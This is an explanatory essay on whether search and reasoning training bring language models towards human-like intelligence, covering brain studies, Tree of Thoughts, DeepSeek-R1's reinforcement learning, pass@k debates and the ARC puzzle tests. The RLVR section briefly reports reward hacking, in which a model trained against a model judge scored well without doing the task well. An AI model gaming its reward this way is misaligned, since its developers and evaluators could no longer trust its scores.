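# Would better reasoning in search-based language models amount to human-like intelligence?

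## The question, and what human intelligence includes

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Early models answered straight away and often failed on problems with several steps. From about 2023, researchers improved them a great deal, first by having a model try several lines of thought and abandon the weak ones, and then by training models to reason at length before answering. Besides this kind of reasoning, human intelligence includes working out what other people think, handling the physical world, and knowing many ordinary things that nobody taught us. Whether better reasoning would supply those is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "human-like" means.

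### Human-level and human-like

A system is human-level at a task when its results match people's, however it gets them. It is human-like when it succeeds, fails and learns in the ways people do. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so it was more than human-level at chess. But it won by examining many millions of positions a second and scoring them with rules people had programmed into it, which is not how any grandmaster plays. It also couldn't learn a new card game in an evening or notice that an opponent was tired, as a grandmaster can.

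A less accurate system can also be the more human-like one. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a computer model of how people judge whether a stack of blocks will fall. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, helped build the model. It reconstructs the scene roughly in three dimensions and briefly simulates what happens next, using something like a video game's physics engine. Because the reconstruction is only approximate, the model rates some stable stacks as unstable, and Tenenbaum reports that people make the same errors in the same way. Engineering software would judge more of the stacks correctly but would be less human-like.

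Language models can match or beat people on a hard test and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's. OpenAI's o1, its first model trained to reason, did as well on the AIME, a difficult national mathematics contest, as the top 0.1 percent of American high school students, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME but scored less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Tenenbaum cites no source for these scores, and later models may well have closed these gaps, but a teenager with a perfect AIME score would not do so badly on the easier contest.

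Human-level intelligence is usually what matters to someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a job. Someone who believes that reasoning is the core of the human mind, and that the rest will follow from it, is making a claim about human-like intelligence. Test scores alone cannot establish that claim, which requires evidence about which questions a model gets wrong and how much practice it needs.

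### Prediction, chains of thought and search

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text taken mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token a little more likely. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write intermediate steps before the answer. Given four tickets at £7 and a discount of £5, it may first write that four sevens are 28, and then that 28 less 5 is 23. The 28 becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the answer, so it does not have to do the whole calculation in one step. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding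 good outcomes), to write long chains of thought before it answers.

If a plain chain of thought starts with a bad step, nothing in the procedure takes the model back to try another. The remedy comes from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who helped found artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, began to describe problem solving as search through a tree. The trunk is the problem, each branch is a possible step, and each fork is a partial solution that leads to further steps. Such trees grow very fast. If every position in a board game allows thirty moves, two moves by each side give 810,000 lines of play. A problem solver cannot examine every branch, so it needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which branches to explore and which to drop.

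Newell and his colleagues proposed search as an account of how people think. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which applied it to language models, notes that a model writing a single chain of reasoning doesn't explore alternative steps, plan, look ahead or backtrack. A search-based language model does these things by generating several possible next steps, judging them, and continuing with or returning to the promising ones. How closely this resembles human thinking depends on which steps the model considers and how it judges them, since the chess computer Deep Blue also searched a tree.

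*Tree of Thoughts* borrows a second idea from psychology, where researchers on decision making distinguish a fast, automatic, unconscious way of thinking (System 1) from a slow, deliberate, conscious one (System 2). People use System 1 to finish the phrase "bread and…" and System 2 to fill in a tax return. The paper likens a language model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and proposes adding a slow planner on top.

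The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because much of what people do best is fast. They see at a glance that a friend is annoyed, and they step over a puddle while talking. A model that lacks such an ability has to use slow reasoning instead. That may work, as it did in chess, where programs used brute-force search in place of a grandmaster's quick judgment of a position. The model would then perform at a human level, but not in a human-like way.

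### Three faculties besides reasoning

Most of the argument about language models concerns three human faculties, though longer lists exist, some of them written to score AI systems.

Mentalising, or theory of mind, means attributing beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and using these to predict their behaviour. A colleague puts her lunch in the kitchen fridge, and somebody moves it to the fridge downstairs while she is in a meeting. You expect her to look in the kitchen, because you keep track of what she believes as well as where the lunch is.

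Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts, so that physical interaction shapes thought. Someone carrying a full cup upstairs slows down as the coffee nears the rim, without having to reason about it. Grounding requires only a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. A program that links the word "cup" to camera images of cups has some grounding but no body.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that most adults apply without effort. If a friend says she left her phone in a taxi, they understand without being told that the phone has moved with the taxi, and why it is worth calling it.

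None of the three seems to be a by-product of language. Tenenbaum points out that mice, which have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, work out how to move their bodies and handle objects to get what they want. Children make sensible guesses about the world well before they speak. In his view, language builds on a mind that already models its surroundings and uses those models to choose actions, and it greatly extends what that mind can do.

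### Language and thought in the brain

The best scientific reason for treating the faculties as separate is that they seem to depend on different areas of the adult brain. A stroke can impair one and leave another intact.

Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, a scan that shows which parts of the brain are active from moment to moment. Researchers locate the language areas in each volunteer by finding the regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. The same volunteer then does arithmetic, or reads a story about someone's mistaken belief, and the researchers check whether those regions respond again.

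*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of such work. The language network, a set of connected areas mostly on the left side of the brain, responds when people understand or produce speech, writing or sign language. It does not respond to mathematics or to reasoning about other minds. A "multiple demand network" responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems, but not to language or social reasoning. A "theory of mind network" responds when people work out what someone else thinks, but not during demanding tasks without social content.

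A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task, but studying people with brain damage is a better test of whether the task depends on that area. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way about and understand what another person believes, as Fedorenko and colleagues recount. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite loss in people with semantic dementia, who can still speak but struggle with tasks that need knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange, even when the task uses pictures. So neither language nor thought seems to be merely a part of the other.

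Logic was the obvious gap in this evidence, since philosophers have tied it to language more closely than anything else. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, set out to fill it. Their volunteers did three kinds of task in the scanner:

- In the induction task they saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. The comparison task was to apply a rule they already had.
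- In the deduction task they judged short arguments in words. Some were easy: if the block is large it is not yellow; it is large; so it is not yellow. Others ran backwards, from "it is yellow" to "it is not large". Both kinds need reading, so the difference in brain activity between them should reflect the logic.
- In the third task they looked at geometric patterns and picked the one that broke the rule.

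The language areas showed little or no response to the extra logical work in any of the three. Two patients with severe aphasia, who both scored at or below chance on understanding sentences, then did the number-list task and a version of the pattern task. They scored 26 and 25 out of 30 on the patterns, and Kean and colleagues describe their performance on the logic tasks as intact. In the scans, induction drew on the multiple demand network, but deduction unexpectedly drew on regions outside both that network and the language network. Reasoning may therefore be more than one faculty, and a model that improves at one kind may not have improved at the other.

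The case is strong but not settled, partly because of a dispute about which patients to study. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports poor reasoning in patients who cannot produce meaningful language and do very badly at matching single words to pictures. Patients whose trouble is mainly with grammar did relatively well, perhaps because they still have some inner speech. According to the paper, many of the famous cases of intact reasoning are patients of this milder kind. The objection has some force, because one of the two patients in the 2026 study, S.A., appears to be the S.A. of *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, who could not name a single picture aloud but scored well on word–picture matching.

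A large stroke usually damages more than the language areas, so a badly injured patient's poor reasoning may come from damage to neighbouring areas rather than from the loss of language. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* offers this explanation for why some patients who have trouble finding words also have trouble sorting objects by a single feature such as colour. For the narrow question of whether adult reasoning needs language, a few patients who reason well without it are stronger evidence than many who reason badly, but there are only a few who reason well.

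Noam Chomsky and other linguists go further and reject the idea that language exists mainly for communication, as The New York Times (2024) reported. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. Language may also matter more while a mind is developing. Kean and colleagues say their results do not address how children learn to reason, and Mahowald and colleagues mention that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. Much of this work comes from one circle of researchers. Fedorenko co-wrote the review, the logic study and the Mahowald paper, and Tenenbaum co-wrote two of the three.

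### Two kinds of competence with language

Mahowald and colleagues used the brain evidence to propose assessing language models on two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It lets an English speaker say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb, and accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, tracking a situation as it changes, and social reasoning.

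Mentalising, common sense and step-by-step reasoning all fall on the functional side. A model can get the form of language right and still lack these abilities. For example, it may handle the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but fail to infer, when told that the syntax has improved, that the semantics has too.

The distinction between formal and functional competence guards against two mistakes. People tend to assume that fluent text has a thinker behind it, because until recently it always did. Critics, on the other hand, sometimes take a blunder in arithmetic as proof that a model has learned nothing about language. When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, models were close to people in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. That assessment is now out of date, since it predates the models trained to reason. The distinction is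 still useful, and *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on what understanding means for such systems, notes that one can use it without accepting the brain evidence.

### From brains to machines

Mahowald and colleagues concede that the brain's use of separate networks for different faculties does not show that better reasoning in a machine would leave its mentalising and common sense unchanged. Systems with different internal designs can behave alike, and brain scans show where an adult does a kind of thinking, not what a learner could pick up from text. Text is full of people guessing at one another's motives and of everyday physical events, so they allow that a model trained only on language could acquire much of functional competence. They also note that common sense appears in text less than its importance would suggest, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. They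 still suspect that a system which uses language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for the two kinds of competence.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for that machinery in five language models. They used ten main tasks, half formal (such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet") and half functional (such as naming the capital of France or remembering which box holds the apple). For each task they found the model's "circuit", the small set of internal connections that preserves at least 85 percent of the model's performance when the researchers corrupt the signals along all the others. A typical circuit held between 1 and 3 percent of a model's connections.

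If the models resembled the brain, their grammar circuits would largely coincide with one another and differ from the rest. But the median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, hardly more than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. When the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, however, it did somewhat better if both tasks were in the same group. On a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance, the medians were 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional ones, against 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. The models therefore have a faint division of labour between formal and functional tasks, but no language region.

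Hanna and colleagues tested small models, of two to eight billion parameters, that had not been trained to reason. They left out social reasoning because such models are generally poor at it. They also point out that neuroscientists disagree about the brain claim itself. Their result shows that a model can handle both kinds of task without a brain-like layout, but not how a current reasoning model divides its work.

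The argument from the brain still supports only a warning about evidence. A higher score in mathematics is not by itself a reason to expect better mentalising, because these abilities are separable in humans, the one kind of general intelligence we know well. Researchers therefore have to test for transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on another. Tenenbaum doubts that transfer will go far enough. He thinks scaling up systems that begin by learning patterns in data is a poor route to human-like intelligence, though a bet worth making for those with the money. He is also developing the rival approach, which starts with explicit models of the world and adds language afterwards.

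### Three questions to ask of each faculty

The first question is whether more reasoning, through search, a longer chain of thought or training to reason, improves a model's performance on tests of mentalising, common sense or physical skill, and by how much.

Human-like intelligence also depends on how a model succeeds. A model that answers as many questions correctly as people do is human-level on that test, but it is not human-like if it makes mistakes when the wording changes in a way no person would notice, or if it needs thousands of examples where a child needs two.

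The last question is whether human-like intelligence needs the faculty at all. Intuition is a poor guide here. Some adults who have lost nearly all of their language still reason, plan and understand other people, even though language seems like the most human of abilities. A body may or may not be dispensable in the same way. The two readings can also give different answers, because a machine might match people's results without a faculty that people rely on.

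## Tree of Thoughts and the models trained to reason

Search and reasoning training improve a language model in different ways, and the way each works affects whether a gain in mathematics is likely to carry over to other tasks.

### A search, step by step

*Tree of Thoughts* tried its method on the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. One such game has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each move replaces two of the numbers with one, so three moves finish the game. The search goes like this:

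1. The model proposes first moves. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. The model rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", by trying a few quick sums and by spotting numbers that are plainly too big or too small. It rates every position three times. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 add up to 36. Subtracting the 10 instead gives 16, and (13 − 10) × 13 gives 39. Nothing gives 24, so this branch deserves an "impossible".
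3. A small program around the model keeps the five best positions and discards the others.
4. The model proposes second moves from the positions that are left. From 4, 4 and 10 it might try 4 + 4 = 8, but 8 and 10 cannot make 24. The move 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6.
5. The last move is 4 × 6 = 24.

The five positions advance side by side, so this version of the search drops bad branches but never returns to an earlier position. A harder task in the paper, five-by-five crosswords, required a search that could back up. The program follows the most promising word until the model rates some remaining clue as impossible to fill, and then the program returns to the previous position and tries the next candidate. The model got 60 percent of the words right with backing up and 20 percent without it.

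The model's judgment was the weak point in the crosswords. It treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda", and sometimes rejected a correct grid. It completed four of the 20 puzzles.

### What the search gained

The paper took its 100 test games from the harder part of a list that ranks games by how long people need to solve them. The model was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest at the time. *Tree of Thoughts* reports these success rates:

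| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answering straight away | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| The most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Search, keeping only the best position | 45% |
| Search, keeping the best five | 74% |

The famous rise from 4 to 74 percent compares one quick attempt with a long search. The 49 percent from a hundred separate chains is a fairer baseline, because those chains take about as much writing as one search (6,700 tokens a game against 5,500). Search added 25 percentage points over that baseline, though it cost more money, 74 cents a game against 47.

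Tree of Thoughts did so by using its computation more effectively. About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after their first move, or the first three words, such as "4 + 9". Continuing a chain from there wastes computation, and a hundred separate chains repeat the same few mistakes.

Other results in the paper suggest where search will not help much. On grade-school word problems, it raised GPT-4's score from 86 to 90 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised the score only from 82 to 83 percent, which the paper attributes to a lack of facts rather than of reasoning. Search also depends heavily on the model's first ideas, which correspond to the fast part of fast and slow thinking. When GPT-4 proposed the moves and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64 percent of the games, compared with 31 percent when the roles were reversed.

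### Q* and the charge of brute force

In November 2023, the public began asking whether search could lead to general intelligence. OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the company had a new model called Q* that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. According to Reuters, these were at grade-school level. Reuters also reported that several employees had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity, but it had not seen the letter, and later reporting did not connect the firing with Q*. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ retraces the story.

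The excitement was about what might come next. The newsletter guessed, without inside sources, that OpenAI wanted to combine a language model with the kind of search that AlphaGo had used. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its neural networks suggested moves, another judged positions, and the program played out thousands of possible games before choosing a move. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to most experts but turned out to be strong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued a month before the rumours that language models need this kind of search too, saying that "to get real creativity you need to search through spaces of possibilities".

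Sceptics object that search is brute force. They argue that a machine that tries enough possibilities will find one that works, as Deep Blue did at chess, and that we learn little about intelligence when it does.

Taken literally, the charge is wrong about language models. The Game of 24 allows at most 36 first moves, then 18, then 6, for a total of 3,888 ways to play. An ordinary program could try them all in less than a second. GPT-4 looked at only some of the moves and used a kind of judgment to choose them. But a high score at the Game of 24 is poor evidence of intelligence, since that ordinary program has none and would get 100 percent.

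A better version of the charge is that these systems don't learn as they search. Understanding AI points out that someone working at a whiteboard does more than run through possible solutions. She learns something about the problem from each failure, so her next idea is better than her last. AlphaGo's networks, by contrast, stayed fixed during a game. The search in *Tree of Thoughts* is arguably worse in this respect, because when the program moves to another branch, it removes the previous one from the model's view, along with whatever the model worked out there.

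The second obstacle described in the newsletter was that a language model would need an automatic way to tell whether its reasoning was right. AlphaGo could practise against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won, but as late as May 2023 OpenAI was paying people to mark 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Models trained to reason have since overcome this obstacle in some subjects and partly removed the first.

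### Search inside the chain of thought

Understanding AI also asked GPT-4 to plan the seating for a wedding with fifteen guests, five tables and a list of who refused to sit with whom. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly, but that left two tables for three guests who would not sit with one another. The article said the model could have backtracked by writing more text, but that this "wouldn't scale well".

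Reasoning models work by writing more text, and this scaled better than the article expected. Asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a model might write that 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, that these cannot make 24, and that it should subtract 9 from 13 instead. It proposes steps, judges them and goes back in one continuous text, with no outside program to manage the branches.

This answers part of the complaint about learning, because the failed attempt stays in the text and the model can take account of it in everything it writes afterwards. But a person at a whiteboard also keeps some of what she has learned for the next problem. The model's parameters do not change while it works, so unless somebody saves the text, it carries nothing over to the next problem.

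OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best public account of how to make one.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

The team began with a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. For the first version, R1-Zero, they gave it no worked examples to imitate. They told it to write out its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it if the final answer was correct and the response followed the requested layout. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

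For every question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. The training program compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If we count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct answers a little more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers a little less likely.

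A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If seven of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets only +0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. Training therefore needs questions that the model solves at least occasionally.

Nobody marks the individual steps, so DeepSeek avoided the expense of labels like OpenAI's 800,000. A mistaken step early in a correct answer gets the same credit as every other step. Over thousands of questions, useful habits should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and so become more common.

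On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average for human contestants. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The finished R1, which was also trained on examples of readable reasoning and ordinary conversation, scored 79.8 percent. It solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which was written after its training, so it was not simply remembering answers.

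One long chain again did much better than many short ones. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, scored 9.3 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4 percent. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to the samples being independent, so that none can build on or correct the others.

We can't say that the model discovered reasoning by itself, because the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a small mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. Text copied from earlier reasoning models cannot explain that gain, though text by human mathematicians may explain much of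 it.

### Why explicit tree search failed at DeepSeek

The same team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which concentrates its search on the branches that look best so far. They had the model divide its answers into steps, used a second model that rated unfinished answers to guide the search over those steps, and trained both models on the results. They planned to repeat this until both became very good, as AlphaGo had.

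The search did not work for DeepSeek. A text can continue in vastly more ways at each point than a chess game can, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch. With that limit, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The rating model caused more trouble. AlphaGo improved because it got better at evaluating positions, but half-finished arguments are hard to evaluate, and DeepSeek could not train a model to do it well enough.

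Guo and colleagues could not use tree search to keep improving the model itself over repeated rounds of training, but they say explicitly that this failure does not show that tree search is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. They also accept that search can help a finished model when it is in use, which is how *Tree of Thoughts* employed it. They did improve the model with a method that needed less computation, in which the model writes one long text and receives a reward at the end.

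### New ability, or better aim

A model whose score rises from 15.6 to 77.9 percent may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have learned to solve nearly every time the problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. The model gets k tries at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any try is right. If each independent try has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all 64 fail is 0.95^64, or about 4 percent, so pass@64 is about 96 percent. If the model has no chance on a single try, more tries do not help. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve given many tries.

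Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of a test's two problems 5 percent of the time. If training raises that rate to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 5 percent to 45, but pass@64 falls from 96 percent to 50.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For the last two, the starting models had already had some further training. The trained versions solved more problems on a single try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved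 about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. Nearly all the problems a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

In 128 tries, a model may reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of the six clear cases on the AIME. The overall result was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

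Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes some answers the base model could already produce more likely, and others less likely. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the smaller model could solve. So the limit seems to come from this training method rather than from the capacity of a small model.

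Their experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. They also left open whether much more training would change the result. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for longer, with precautions to keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. The model improved by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles suggests that the training did more than refine what the model could already do. But both sides expect higher scores, so the gains alone are not enough to decide between them.

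*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives a more direct reply. It followed individual problems that the model could not solve at the start and found that a fair number became solvable during training, including some on a separate test. The paper attributes the fall in pass@256 to overtraining. Once a model usually solves a problem, further practice on it only narrows the range of things the model will try. Pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's.

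*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gives but did not change its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings seem to disagree, but both can be right because the first paper also reports features that the base model already had and that training only strengthened, and it describes the group of new features as small.

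Judging by these studies, such training now seems to add some ability, at least in the small models that anyone can test, but most of the improvement still seems to come from solving more reliably the problems that the model could already sometimes solve. That reliability is valuable. A student who solved one problem in twenty before a course and nine in ten after it has learned something by any normal standard. Getting a correct answer somewhere in 256 tries is also of little use to somebody who can't tell which answer is correct.

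The difference matters for human-like intelligence, though. If training mostly strengthens what the base model can already do, better reasoning may bring out a weak grasp of other people or everyday physics, but it is unlikely to create one that the base model lacks.

A model may also stop using its new methods when the subject changes. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used tasks that showed which strategy a model was using. A model could learn the intended strategy, solve the training task with it, and then fall back on a more fragile one in another domain. People do this too, but it means that a high score after training does not show that the model will reason the same way elsewhere.

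### Answers a computer can check

All of this training needs a reward that a computer can calculate millions of times without crediting bad answers. The computer can compare the model's final number with the known answer in mathematics, or run the model's code on a set of tests in programming. Few other subjects allow such automatic checks. No program can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or whether a manager was right to let a mistake pass.

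The obvious substitute is a second model that scores the answers. Guo and colleagues used one for general conversation and found that longer training against it led to reward hacking, where the model being trained scores well without doing the task well. So they used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. A model judge worked better where the correct answer was short and known in advance, because it only had to compare the two answers.

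Even a reliable check can be too slow. The team did little reinforcement learning on large software projects because testing each attempt took so long. Robots would presumably have the same trouble, since they would have to wait for physical events, such as a cup falling.

R1-Zero improved most on the kind of task it was rewarded for. It learned only from tasks with checkable answers. Compared with the base model, its AIME score rose by 62 points, but its score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose only from 64.4 to 68.9 percent, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 58.6 to 46.6 percent. The team then added other kinds of examples and rewards, and the finished R1 did well on both the knowledge test and the instruction test. It also improved on questions in the social sciences and humanities. This surprised the team, who thought that a long chain of thought might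 help the model understand the question.

A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that on problems where models fail to improve, even correct answers often rested on poor reasoning. Training the model on other, easier problems did not improve its reasoning on these. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a good argument and a shortcut that happened to work.

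Some questions outside mathematics also have checkable answers, including where a colleague will look for her lunch and many questions of common sense. Developers could train models on thousands of them. But a model rewarded for correct answers might learn what people believe and want, or it might learn the usual patterns in such questions and their answers, and the reward would be the same in both cases.

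## New puzzles: the ARC tests

A test that separates reasoning from practice needs problems unlike any in the model's training data. In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a collection of such problems called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Language models failed most of them for five years, until developers trained models to reason. The best models now solve nearly all of them, and nearly all of those in a harder sequel. The ARC results are the strongest evidence that better reasoning leads towards general intelligence.

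### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet introduced the puzzles in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people pass the same driving test, one after ten lessons and the other after sixty. They drive equally well, but the first learned more efficiently, unless she had years of experience driving a tractor before her lessons. A fair comparison therefore has to account for what each learner already knew, how much each practiced, and how far the test differed from the practice.

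By this standard, Deep Blue had great skill at chess but hardly any intelligence. A language model trained on a million algebra problems may beat a student who has done a hundred and still be less intelligent.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds competitions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

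### From examples to a rule

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple puzzle of this kind might go as follows:

1. The first example has a green square outline, another green outline with a gap in one side, and a single red cell in the corner. In the second grid, red fills the complete square, and nothing else has changed.
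2. The next example has two complete blue outlines, one blue outline with a gap, and a yellow cell in the corner. In the second grid, yellow fills both complete outlines.
3. The new grid has a complete L-shaped outline, a square with a gap, and an orange cell in the corner.

After the first example, the rule could be to fill one shape with red, but the second example rules that out. The simplest rule that fits both is to fill every closed shape with the colour of the corner cell. The answer is therefore the new grid with orange inside the L and the other square still empty. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

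Solving this puzzle takes no schooling, because the ARC puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object holds together or that a shape has an inside and an outside. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle. A language model usually gets the grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, so it may have to work out from the numbers where the gap in the outline is, which a person sees at a glance.

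### The rise in scores

In 2020 the best program in a public competition solved about 20 percent of a hidden set of puzzles. It used brute force, trying combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the examples. Making language models larger did little to improve their scores. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the language models of March 2026 did poorly on the original puzzles if they could not reason before answering.

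Reasoning led to much higher scores. In December 2024 Chollet announced that an early version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had solved 75.7 percent of a hidden set of puzzles at a cost of about $20 each. With about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained that version on the public practice puzzles, so it had already seen puzzles of this kind.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle may combine several rules, or give a symbol a meaning that the solver has to work out. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average. In May 2025, o3 scored about 3 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November.

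Small systems improved almost as much. The foundation's yearly competition limits how much computation an entry can use. ARC Prize reported that the 2025 winner solved 24 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that the next year's winner solved 91.25 percent. It also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. That model is almost nine thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so some of these puzzles evidently require much less than general intelligence.

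### Practice on similar puzzles

People normally take an ARC test without practice, but models may have practiced. A computer can check the answer to an ARC puzzle, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened with both sets of puzzles, intentionally or not.

Its evidence is a line in the chain of thought of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model was given a puzzle as numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Its training data therefore almost certainly included ARC puzzles. The line is weaker evidence that the model was trained heavily on them, because the public puzzles have been on the web since 2019 and any model trained on the web could have picked up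 the colours.

The foundation kept the test puzzles secret, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But the models may have been very familiar with this kind of puzzle. If so, under Chollet's definition, the same score indicates less intelligence in a model than in a person who has never seen such a puzzle.

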